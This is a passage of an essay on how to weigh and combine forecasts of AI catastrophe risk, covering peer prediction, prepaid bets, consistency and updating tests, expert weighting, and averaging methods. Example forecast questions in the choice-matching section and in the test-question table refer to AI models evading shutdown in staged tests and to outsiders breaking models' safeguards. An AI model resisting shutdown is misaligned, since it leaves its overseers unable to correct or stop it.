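Some versions of peer prediction make lying in unison less profitable. Each person answers several questions, and two people are paid when their answers to the same question match more often than their answers to unrelated questions, so people who always say "no" earn nothing. One method of this general kind slightly improved answer quality in trials with students grading each other's work and with online workers.

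Another approach, choice-matching, ties an unverifiable answer to a forecast that can be checked. A forecaster might say whether the risk from AI this century is above 5%, and also give the chance that AI will evade shutdown in tests by 2030. Part of the forecaster's pay would depend on the accuracy of the shutdown forecasts made by everyone who gave the same answer about the century. A sceptic who pretended to be worried would be paid partly on forecasts that the sceptic considers too high. This works only if the two beliefs are correlated. Researchers in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to fund reforestation, and a survey found that only 54% of participants expected the two to rise together, while 25% expected the opposite.

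The best evidence that rewards can help when the outcome is unknown comes from an experiment on "peer betting", in which people bet on other people's answers. Participants had to pick the correct box of marbles from two, and could do extra tasks to see more marbles. Those betting on their peers' answers did more tasks than those paid a fixed fee, but fewer than those betting on the correct box. People who did more tasks also answered more accurately. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for policy or business.

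Two recent proposals settle prediction markets without waiting for the outcome. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a play-money market that ends with a random draw. If the final price is 30%, "yes" wins with a probability of 30%. The paper argues that such a market can easily reach an equilibrium in which people share their information openly by chat. But a share that pays $1 with a probability of 30% is worth 30 cents whether or not 30% is a good estimate, and the same is true at any other price. *Evidence Markets* (2026) instead resolves the market on evidence that participants submit and outsiders can inspect. Someone then has to judge the evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the usual guarantees of peer prediction do not straightforwardly apply if traders are also the judges.

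Atanasov and colleagues tested a more modest option, scoring resolved forecasts against outcomes and open ones against the crowd's forecasts. In data from two past tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had resolved. The crowd-based scores worked extremely well in one tournament but barely worked in the other.

### Bets paid in advance

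An ordinary bet on human extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because nobody would be left to pay. A prepaid bet avoids this problem by paying that person first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay $100 immediately to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. In return, Yudkowsky promised to pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

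If the world survives, this is a 13-year loan at 5.5% interest above inflation. Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of doom by 2030 is above

1 − (1 + i)^13 ÷ 2

where i is the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow. If he could borrow at 2%, he should accept only if he puts the chance above 35%. At 4%, the threshold falls to 17%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, so someone with expensive debts might take the money without expecting doom at all.

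Caplan's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. Someone who could earn 2% elsewhere would expect to gain by lending the $100 if they put the chance of doom anywhere below 35%, so a person who believed 0.2% and one who believed 20% would both accept. The stakes were also small enough that either man could have bet mainly to make a point.

Larger stakes would bring a different problem, because someone lending $100,000 will want security for repayment. A borrower who expects the world to end gains from the money only by spending it before then, and they cannot spend money held as security.

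### The argument from interest rates

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets already reveal what investors expect from AI. People who think they will soon be dead have less reason to save, and so do people who think AI will soon make everyone rich. If many investors believed either, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. A standard economic model gives roughly

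real interest rate = impatience + annual chance of extinction + g × annual growth in consumption

where g measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5% and g is 1. The rate is then 2.5%. A 3% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 5.5%, and growth of 10% a year without that danger would raise it to 11%. Long-term rates were far too low in early 2023 for investors to have been expecting either outcome soon, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades.

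This is reasonable evidence about what investors believed, but only for large and fairly near risks. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, would raise the interest rate by only 0.14 percentage points. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations all move rates by more than that.

Low rates also do not show that investors were right. A trader who expects extinction can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors become worried and sell while there is still time to spend the money. As in a self-resolving market, the trader's reward depends on what other traders later believe, so a correct minority may have little reason to trade and the price can stay wrong. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, since companies borrowing heavily to build data centres could push rates up even if nobody expected extinction or sudden riches.

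## Checking a forecaster's consistency and changes of mind

A reader can also test forecasters without an outcome or a second panel by comparing each forecaster's forecasts with one another. Forecasts from the same day may contradict each other, and a series of forecasts over time may change more, or less, than new evidence could justify.

### Risk over different time spans

Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at a constant 1% a year should put it at 63.4% over a century, because 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

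Researchers applied a consistency check to forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997 about countries acquiring nuclear weapons. If a forecaster gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring them within 5 years, and the risk stays constant, the forecasts for 10 and 25 years should be 36% and 67%. People's longer-range forecasts differed from the figures implied by their 5-year forecasts by 8 percentage points on average. Simply adding up the risk for each 5-year period fitted worse, with an average gap of 10 points. Most people whose 5-year forecast was above zero raised their later forecasts too little, as if they were anchored to their first number.

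The proliferation experts, who were also more accurate than the non-experts, came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency and accuracy go together, but the evidence is weak, because across both subjects expertise did not significantly predict how well forecasts fitted the formula. The coarse scale also made some consistent forecasters look inconsistent. Someone who believed the risk was 4% over 5 years had to answer zero, but should then have answered 10% for 10 years and 20% for 25. The real risk may not have been constant either. No country on the list went nuclear after 2006, so forecasts that levelled off were arguably right.

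The same check on the average nuclear-war forecasts from 1997 gives a striking result. The "constant risk" columns extend each group's 10-year forecast.

| Deadline | Experts | Constant risk | Non-experts | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 2047 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 2097 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts look almost perfectly consistent, unlike the non-experts, but averages can mislead. Suppose one person puts the risk at zero and another puts it at 26% per decade, and both expect it to stay constant. Their average is 13% for ten years but only 48% for a century, close to what the non-experts said. The non-experts may look inconsistent only because they disagreed more with one another.

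A forecaster who expects the risk to change can depart from the formula without contradiction. The only strict rule is that the total risk cannot fall as the period grows. The formula still helps work out what someone must believe. The XPT superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe imply a risk of about 0.001% a year until 2030 and about 0.04% a year for the next two decades, roughly thirty times as high. That increase makes sense if dangerous systems arrive after 2030. A superforecaster who now expects them sooner should raise the pre-2030 figure.

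### Whether consistent people are more accurate

Contradictory forecasts can always be made consistent in a way that improves their total Brier score, where lower is better, whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning and, asked separately, a 40% chance of losing. Lowering both figures by 10 points, to 70% and 30%, reduces the total score by 0.02 whoever wins. Lowering only the first figure, to 60%, also removes the contradiction but makes the total worse if the candidate wins. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that removing each judge's contradictions made that judge's forecasts more accurate, and that combining several judges' forecasts improved accuracy further.

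Consistency can also help show whom to trust. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* gives more weight to people whose related forecasts fit together, and some schemes of this kind have made group forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) explain the benefit by noting that some problems, such as combining several pieces of statistical evidence, can be solved only by following the rules of probability, and that on other questions consistent answers suggest someone knows the subject. They also find that weighting by consistency sometimes makes the group less accurate, especially when the weights are extreme.

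Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, discuss theories on which accurate judgments need not be consistent. If the true chance of rain is 10%, a forecaster who gives 12% for rain and 80% for no rain is inconsistent, because the two should add up to 100%, but is much closer to the truth than one who gives 60% and 40%, which do add up.

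Researchers can run larger tests on AI forecasters because they can ask them thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to models of that period. It measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | News questions |
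|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was by far the most informative of these, probably in part because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the second check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The result is encouraging for anyone assessing an argument like Carlsmith's, which multiplies conditional probabilities. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and more capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate without either quality causing the other.

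Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 still gave contradictory forecasts when it answered related questions separately. Adjusting the forecasts just enough to remove every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and another method that removed every contradiction made it 4% worse. The best method trained a second model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. It left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%, and most of that gain disappeared when the second model was not given the reasoning.

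Newer models do better on simpler checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two checks that compare the possible outcomes of a single event. For both people and models, a contradiction is probably most useful as a reason to ask which number is wrong. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration raised an estimate tenfold after noticing such a contradiction.

### How much a forecast should move

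Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of how people change their minds. It requires only the series of probabilities that someone gave, and uses two quantities:

movement = sum of (new forecast − old forecast)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is the forecast probability times one minus that probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster at 30% will learn the answer tomorrow. The forecast has a 30% chance of rising by 0.7 and a 70% chance of falling by 0.3, so the expected movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Uncertainty also falls by 0.21, from 0.3 × 0.7 to zero.

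The rule holds however the news arrives. For a single change from p to q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

As with cruxes, a rational forecaster's expected change is zero, so the whole expression averages zero too.

Here is an invented series for one event:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | | 0.2100 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
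| 60% | 0.1225 | 0.2400 |

The total movement is 0.155, but uncertainty has risen by 0.03 instead of falling. Total movement will reach 0.315 if the event happens and 0.515 if it does not. Both are well above the expected 0.21, so this forecaster seems to revise their forecasts too much.

But a reader can conclude almost nothing from one series, because surprising news sometimes comes and then reverses. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, if a forecaster started at 30%, movement would have to exceed about 2.5 before a reader could say with 95% confidence that the forecaster wasn't rational. A single series can never show that someone moved too little. In one of their examples, a politician will win an election if no gaffe occurs during a long campaign. As days pass without a gaffe, a rational forecast rises to 100% in such small steps that total movement is close to zero. If no catastrophe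 comes, a forecast of one should fall in the same way.

Over many series of forecasts, luck averages out and a forecaster's habits become visible. Suppose someone starts at 50% and gets evidence that justifies 60%, but jumps to 80%. By the time the answer is known, their movement will average 0.37, when it should average 0.25. If the evidence justifies 80% but they stubbornly move only to 60%, it will average 0.21, which is too low. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across all the series is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 15 resolved questions if the forecasts start at 30%, but about 300 if they start at 1%, so the test is of little use for forecasts of rare disasters.

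### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made the most forecasts. Overreaction therefore seems to be a lasting trait, which makes it useful for judging individuals. Careless reporting could also cause extra movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this much.

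An algorithm's predictions of who would win baseball games moved 7% too little. Prices on a betting exchange moved about 5% too much, but the excess fell to about 1% when the smallest trades were excluded.

A forecaster can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and the two faults can offset each other in the average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found both faults in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Someone following AI might therefore make too much of each week's product launches and too little of a rare result that should change their forecast a lot.

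In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions that language models expressed before and after reasoning about a question. A rational forecaster's first opinion should not predict the direction of the change, but the models' opinions usually shifted further in the direction they already leaned. Models that did this more were also less accurate on questions with known answers.

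### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly since it published AI 2027 in April 2025. In that scenario, AI fully automates coding by about the start of 2027. By January 2026, the project's own forecasts were much later for a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts moved mainly because the project's new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before that milestone.

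| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row concerns a harder milestone, AI that could replace the best human researchers, so the final change is larger than it looks.

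Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave specific reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had kept up the fast trend in the length of tasks AI could do. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Small changes like these can move a date a long way. If a milestone is ten doublings away, the shorter doubling time alone brings it forward by 15 months.

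In August, Lifland and colleagues added two new methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. These gave dates similar to the old method's, and the team described the overall change as slight. In November, they reacted mainly to a METR report's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

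These changes may be noise. The authors moved their forecast later and then earlier within two years, and the last change depended heavily on one report, which gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the recent changes but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks many people are correcting an earlier failure to react, since AI companies had already described how fast they were moving.

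The movement test cannot settle this directly, because Augenblick and Rabin show that it fails for estimates of a quantity, such as a date, unless the forecaster also says how uncertain they are. A reader has to turn the dates into probabilities first. Suppose Kokotajlo's successive chances of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 were 60% in April 2025, then 35%, 55%, 75% and 90%. These figures are invented, but the last four fit his published medians. Total movement would be 0.165, close to the 0.15 fall in uncertainty, and under the rule the two should be equal on average.

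Lifland's last change is the most dramatic, but it is not extreme either. If he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 10% chance in August, a rational forecaster starting from there could reach 55% up to 18% of the time (10/55). So the revisions look more like responses to evidence than noise. The authors named new evidence each time, and a result with a probability below 4% under their model should change their minds considerably. A swing back to 2030 without equally strong evidence would be evidence of noise.

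### Dates that always recede and estimates that never move

A forecaster can rationally keep postponing a predicted date. Someone who puts the chance of an event at a constant 13% a year will always give it even odds of happening within five years, so the date moves back one year for each year without the event. But at 13% a year, there is only a 6% chance of going 20 years without the event, so a forecaster who sees that happen should doubt the 13%. Kurzweil and the forecasters of a world oil peak postponed their dates so often that they should have allowed for the next delay in advance.

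An estimate that never changes can be suspicious. Suppose someone says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the years. If none has happened by 2063, halfway through that period, the chance for the remaining years should be about 5%. Someone who still says 10% has doubled their estimate of the yearly risk, perhaps without noticing, and should be able to explain why.

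None of these checks can show that a forecaster is right. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who reasons perfectly from false assumptions about the world will pass their test. In their simulations, the test almost never flagged people who started from the wrong probability but handled new evidence correctly. A person who gives human extinction a probability of zero at every date, and never changes it, passes every check. Two forecasters who put the risk at 1% and 0.001% a year can be equally consistent, although their estimates differ a thousandfold.

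## Turning the evidence into weights

Consistency checks can lower a reader's trust in a forecaster, but they cannot help the reader choose between two forecasters who both pass. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance of a rare reactor accident, because they often have little data and several experts who disagree. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed weighting such experts by how well they answer test questions, a method Cooke named the classical model. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its uses, which include nuclear safety in Europe and the United States and the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018.

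### How the classical model works

In the method Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, an analyst first collects test questions from the experts' own field, usually about ten. The experts must not know the answers, but the analyst either knows them or soon will. For each question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The first score, called statistical accuracy, measures calibration. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, such an expert would have three or more true values fall outside their ranges 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says a hazard has affected between 5% and 10% of a population is more informative than one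 who says between 3% and 90%.

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

Here is an invented panel of three experts who each answered ten questions:

| Expert | True values outside the ranges | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 0% |

C gets no weight because the model drops experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff at the level that gives the weighted panel the best score. In real panels, informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three and accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The analyst then applies the weights to the panel's answers to the question that matters, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt.

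### Whether these weights beat equal ones

Analysts can rarely check the final answer, because they turn to experts only when nobody can observe it. Cooke and colleagues therefore took 49 studies with 530 experts, set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study, and tried them on the rest. The performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 studies, and the combined score was typically 1.63 times as high.

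All of that gain came from narrower ranges. The equally weighted panels had better statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Engineers who need a usable range may accept lower accuracy to get a narrower one, but this is less attractive for a catastrophe, where the worst mistake is to give too little probability to the extreme outcome.

The experts did differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times, which should make no difference if the experts differ only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, which would happen by chance in only two or three studies.

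Critics have doubted that the weights work beyond the questions used to set them. *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) raised this doubt and asked whether the weights encourage honest answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies by other researchers found no significant difference.

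Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Each removal tilts the weights towards whoever did worse on the removed question. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often. The two deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, however, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the panel's combined probability for the missing tail is only 32%.

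This reply is convincing, but larger splits leave a different problem. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which 13 questions set them. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. Bolger and Rowe (2015) also criticized weighting by performance in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015), in a reply of the same title, objected that they had not used the public data on how experts perform. Much of the favorable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though the data are open to anyone.

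Asking experts for ranges may help more than weighting the experts by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, and the true number was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' distributions, the median of the result was close to 200 with either equal weights or performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the distributions. Cooke (2008) had earlier reported no significant difference between the two kinds of weights in how close the medians came to the truth.

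### Test questions for an AI catastrophe

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, therefore rank test questions by how closely they resemble the real question. The best are predictions in the same field that resolve soon after the experts answer. Predictions in a neighbouring field are acceptable, as are past results in the same field that the experts have not seen. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. In a study of a parasite that had newly infected one species of oyster, for example, the analysts asked about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

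For AI catastrophe, an analyst could ask questions like these:

| Part of the argument | Possible test question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | How long a task will the best public model complete half the time next June? | Prediction, same field |
| It is dangerous | In what share of staged tests will the next model from a named company try to avoid shutdown? | Prediction, same field |
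| Defences fail | How many days after release will outsiders first break that model's safeguards? | Prediction, same field |
| Defences fail | How long did regulators take to act after each of ten industrial accidents? | Past result, neighbouring field |
| The result is that bad | What share of people survived the collapse of certain past societies? | Past result, neighbouring field |

The questions further down the table are less like the real one, and that is where most of the disagreement between worried and unworried forecasters lies. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields. They also want test questions to have exactly the same format as the real one, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. All five questions in the table have a quantity as the answer, whereas extinction is a single event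 that either happens or does not. An analyst could ask about many unlikely yes-or-no events, but would need hundreds of them to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 0.1% from one who should have said 1%.

Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Their ideal subject is something like the toxicity of a new chemical, which scientists could measure in principle. Scientists could similarly test whether an AI system can copy itself, but whether governments would respond in time depends heavily on human behaviour. An analyst could reasonably use the classical model to weight experts on the technical steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, and weight them equally on the other steps.

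### What predicts accuracy without a long record

Many people who give estimates of AI risk have never answered a set of test questions. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied how to pick good forecasters from among such people, using two seasons of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Before the forecasting began, participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, these explained 14% of the differences in skill among volunteers in 2018 and 11% among paid online workers in 2019. Once about 20 questions had resolved, a forecaster's record in the tournament predicted skill better than all of these combined.

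That record included effort as well as accuracy. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past scores did.

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared many more predictors, using data on 515 people from an earlier tournament. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people chosen at random, the one who does better on the predictor is also the more accurate forecaster. This conversion assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

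| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the group's consensus | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Having an advanced degree | About 0 | 50% |
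| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 | 50% |

Closeness to the consensus is useful early because it can be measured before outcomes are known. Even people's first forecasts on each question gave a correlation of 0.52. People in the tournament also rated themselves as "foxes", who draw on many ideas, or "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but these ratings did not significantly predict their accuracy. Tetlock's early work had found that foxes were better calibrated, and Dan Luu's comparison of futurists supported that finding.

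These results come from short-range questions. The median question in the larger comparison was open for 81 days, and the averages in the two later seasons were 68 and 87 days. The closest thing to evidence about longer horizons is a correlation of 0.53 between political experts' calibration on short-range and long-range questions, which Atanasov and Himmelstein take from Tetlock's 2005 book. That correlation is encouraging, but the forecasts behind it covered years, not decades.

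Atanasov and Himmelstein expect that in a public tournament on existential risk, past accuracy would add little at first, because few questions would have resolved, and comparisons with the consensus would add the most. The second expectation is doubtful for AI, because closeness to the consensus predicts accuracy only where the consensus is roughly right, and in the XPT it was badly wrong about AI progress. Superforecasters and AI experts also had different consensuses, so a reader would first have to choose which group to trust, which is the original problem. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that comparisons with the consensus may miss accurate people with unusual views.

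Weighting by skill improves a group's forecasts only modestly. Himmelstein and colleagues used it to cut the error from 0.271 to 0.236 in the first season and from 0.339 to 0.323 in the second, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. More sophisticated measures of skill added little to simple ones, so a reader can use rough weights with little loss of accuracy.

### A checklist for ignored warnings

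A method that favors the consensus gives little weight to a lone expert who sees a danger others have missed. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, tried to describe such people in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

Clarke and Eddy studied disasters that someone had predicted in vain, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and drew from them a four-part checklist. The first part covers the warning, for example whether it concerns something that has never happened before. The second covers the people who could act on it, who may each think it is someone else's job. The third covers the person giving the warning, who is typically a proven technical expert, data-driven, anxious, and sometimes hard to get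 on with. The fourth covers the critics, who may have careers or money at stake. Clarke and Eddy then applied the checklist to living people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about AI.

A serious weakness of the checklist is that all the past cases behind it are warnings that came true. Clarke and Eddy did not try it on a matching set of warnings that failed, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Hubbert and Ehrlich, whose main warnings failed, would have scored well. Hubbert was an expert with data, he predicted a decline that the country had never seen, and his main opponents worked for an agency with its own estimates to defend. Ehrlich was a trained scientist who felt a strong duty to speak out.

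Suppose that 80% of neglected experts who are right fit the description, as do 50% of those who are wrong. A match is then only 1.6 times as likely for a correct warning as for a wrong one. If one such warning in 20 is correct, a match raises the chance from 5% to about 8%. Several items on the list also have no bearing on whether a warning is true, because they are reasons officials ignore false alarms as well. The list is therefore useful for choosing which warnings to investigate properly, but a match is weak evidence that a warning is correct.

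### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

A reader who has settled on weights must still choose how to combine the estimates. After two months of argument, the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 10.1%.

The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking their geometric mean, as Rosenberg and colleagues did for milestones. The odds here are 0.25 and about 0.0012:

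√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

The choice of method therefore changes the answer by a factor of about six, although the two people and their weights are the same.

A worried forecaster dominates the average of the probabilities, while an extremely confident sceptic can dominate the average of the log-odds. If the sceptic's estimate falls a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the average of the probabilities barely moves, from 10.06% to 10.00%, but the average of the log-odds falls tenfold, to 0.17%. If the sceptic says zero, averaging the log-odds gives zero whatever the other person thinks.

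Averaging the probabilities is correct if the reader thinks one of the two forecasters has the right model of the world but does not know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, the total risk cannot be less than 10%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both forecasters are making noisy guesses at the same number and are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. It is also convenient because, as Colson and Cooke mention, new evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio gives the same result whether the reader updates the forecasts before or after combining them.

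Colson and Cooke warn that geometric methods concentrate probability where experts agree. The concerned participant and the sceptic agree that a catastrophe will probably not happen, which is why the geometric result is low. They had shared their evidence for weeks and still disagreed about how the world works, so their dispute looks more like one between rival models than like noise. This favors the ordinary average, but giving the alarming model a weight of 50% is a large concession, and a reader who does so should have a better reason than not knowing what weight to choose.

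Recruiting more people does not remove the difficulty. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that experts' estimates of quantities are sometimes wrong by such large factors that their average may never converge, however many experts take part. An average of probabilities does converge, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but its value still depends on the mix of people in the group.

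### A worked example

Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, forecaster B puts it at 0.12%, and a reader gives them equal weight. A also gave some AI milestone an 80% chance, while B gave it 10%. If the milestone occurs, the odds become 8 to 1 in A's favor by Bayes' rule.

As with the XPT's ratio of 65 to 1, the reader should not use the full factor. A similar earlier milestone has already counted in A's favor, and the reader judges that about half of the new result repeats the same information. One simple correction is to take the square root of the factor, which counts the result as half of an independent one and gives 2.8.

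The milestone also concerned capability, while A and B differ mainly about whether defences will hold. The reader again gives a 30% chance that skill at judging capability carries over to judging defences, and otherwise keeps the weights equal. The weight on A is then 0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 50%, or 57%.

| Stage | Weight on A | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the milestone | 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
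| Full factor of 8 | 89% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Discounted for correlation | 74% | 14.8% | 5.8% |
| Discounted for relevance too | 57% | 11.5% | 2.5% |

An impressive success for A therefore moves the combined estimate by only one or two percentage points. If the milestone had not happened, the same discounts would have given A a weight of 45% and a combined estimate of 9.0% or 1.3%. The discounts are guesses, and they matter more than the exact forecasts. A reader who thought that skill at judging capability always carried over to judging defences would use the figures in the third row.

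A's and B's estimates have stayed fixed in the example so far, but the milestone may change them too. Suppose A had said in advance that the milestone would raise their estimate from 20% to 22%, and B had said it would raise theirs from 0.12% to 1%. With the same weights, averaging probabilities now gives a combined estimate of 13.0%, and averaging log-odds gives 6.3%. When log-odds are averaged, B's revised estimate affects the result much more than the reader's revised weights do. This is a practical reason to ask forecasters for conditional estimates before the result is known.

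### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there is no good reference class for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging events this rare.

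Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. A democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor think an expert's feeling expressed as a number doesn't qualify. They worry that the decimal places make a guess look like a measurement.

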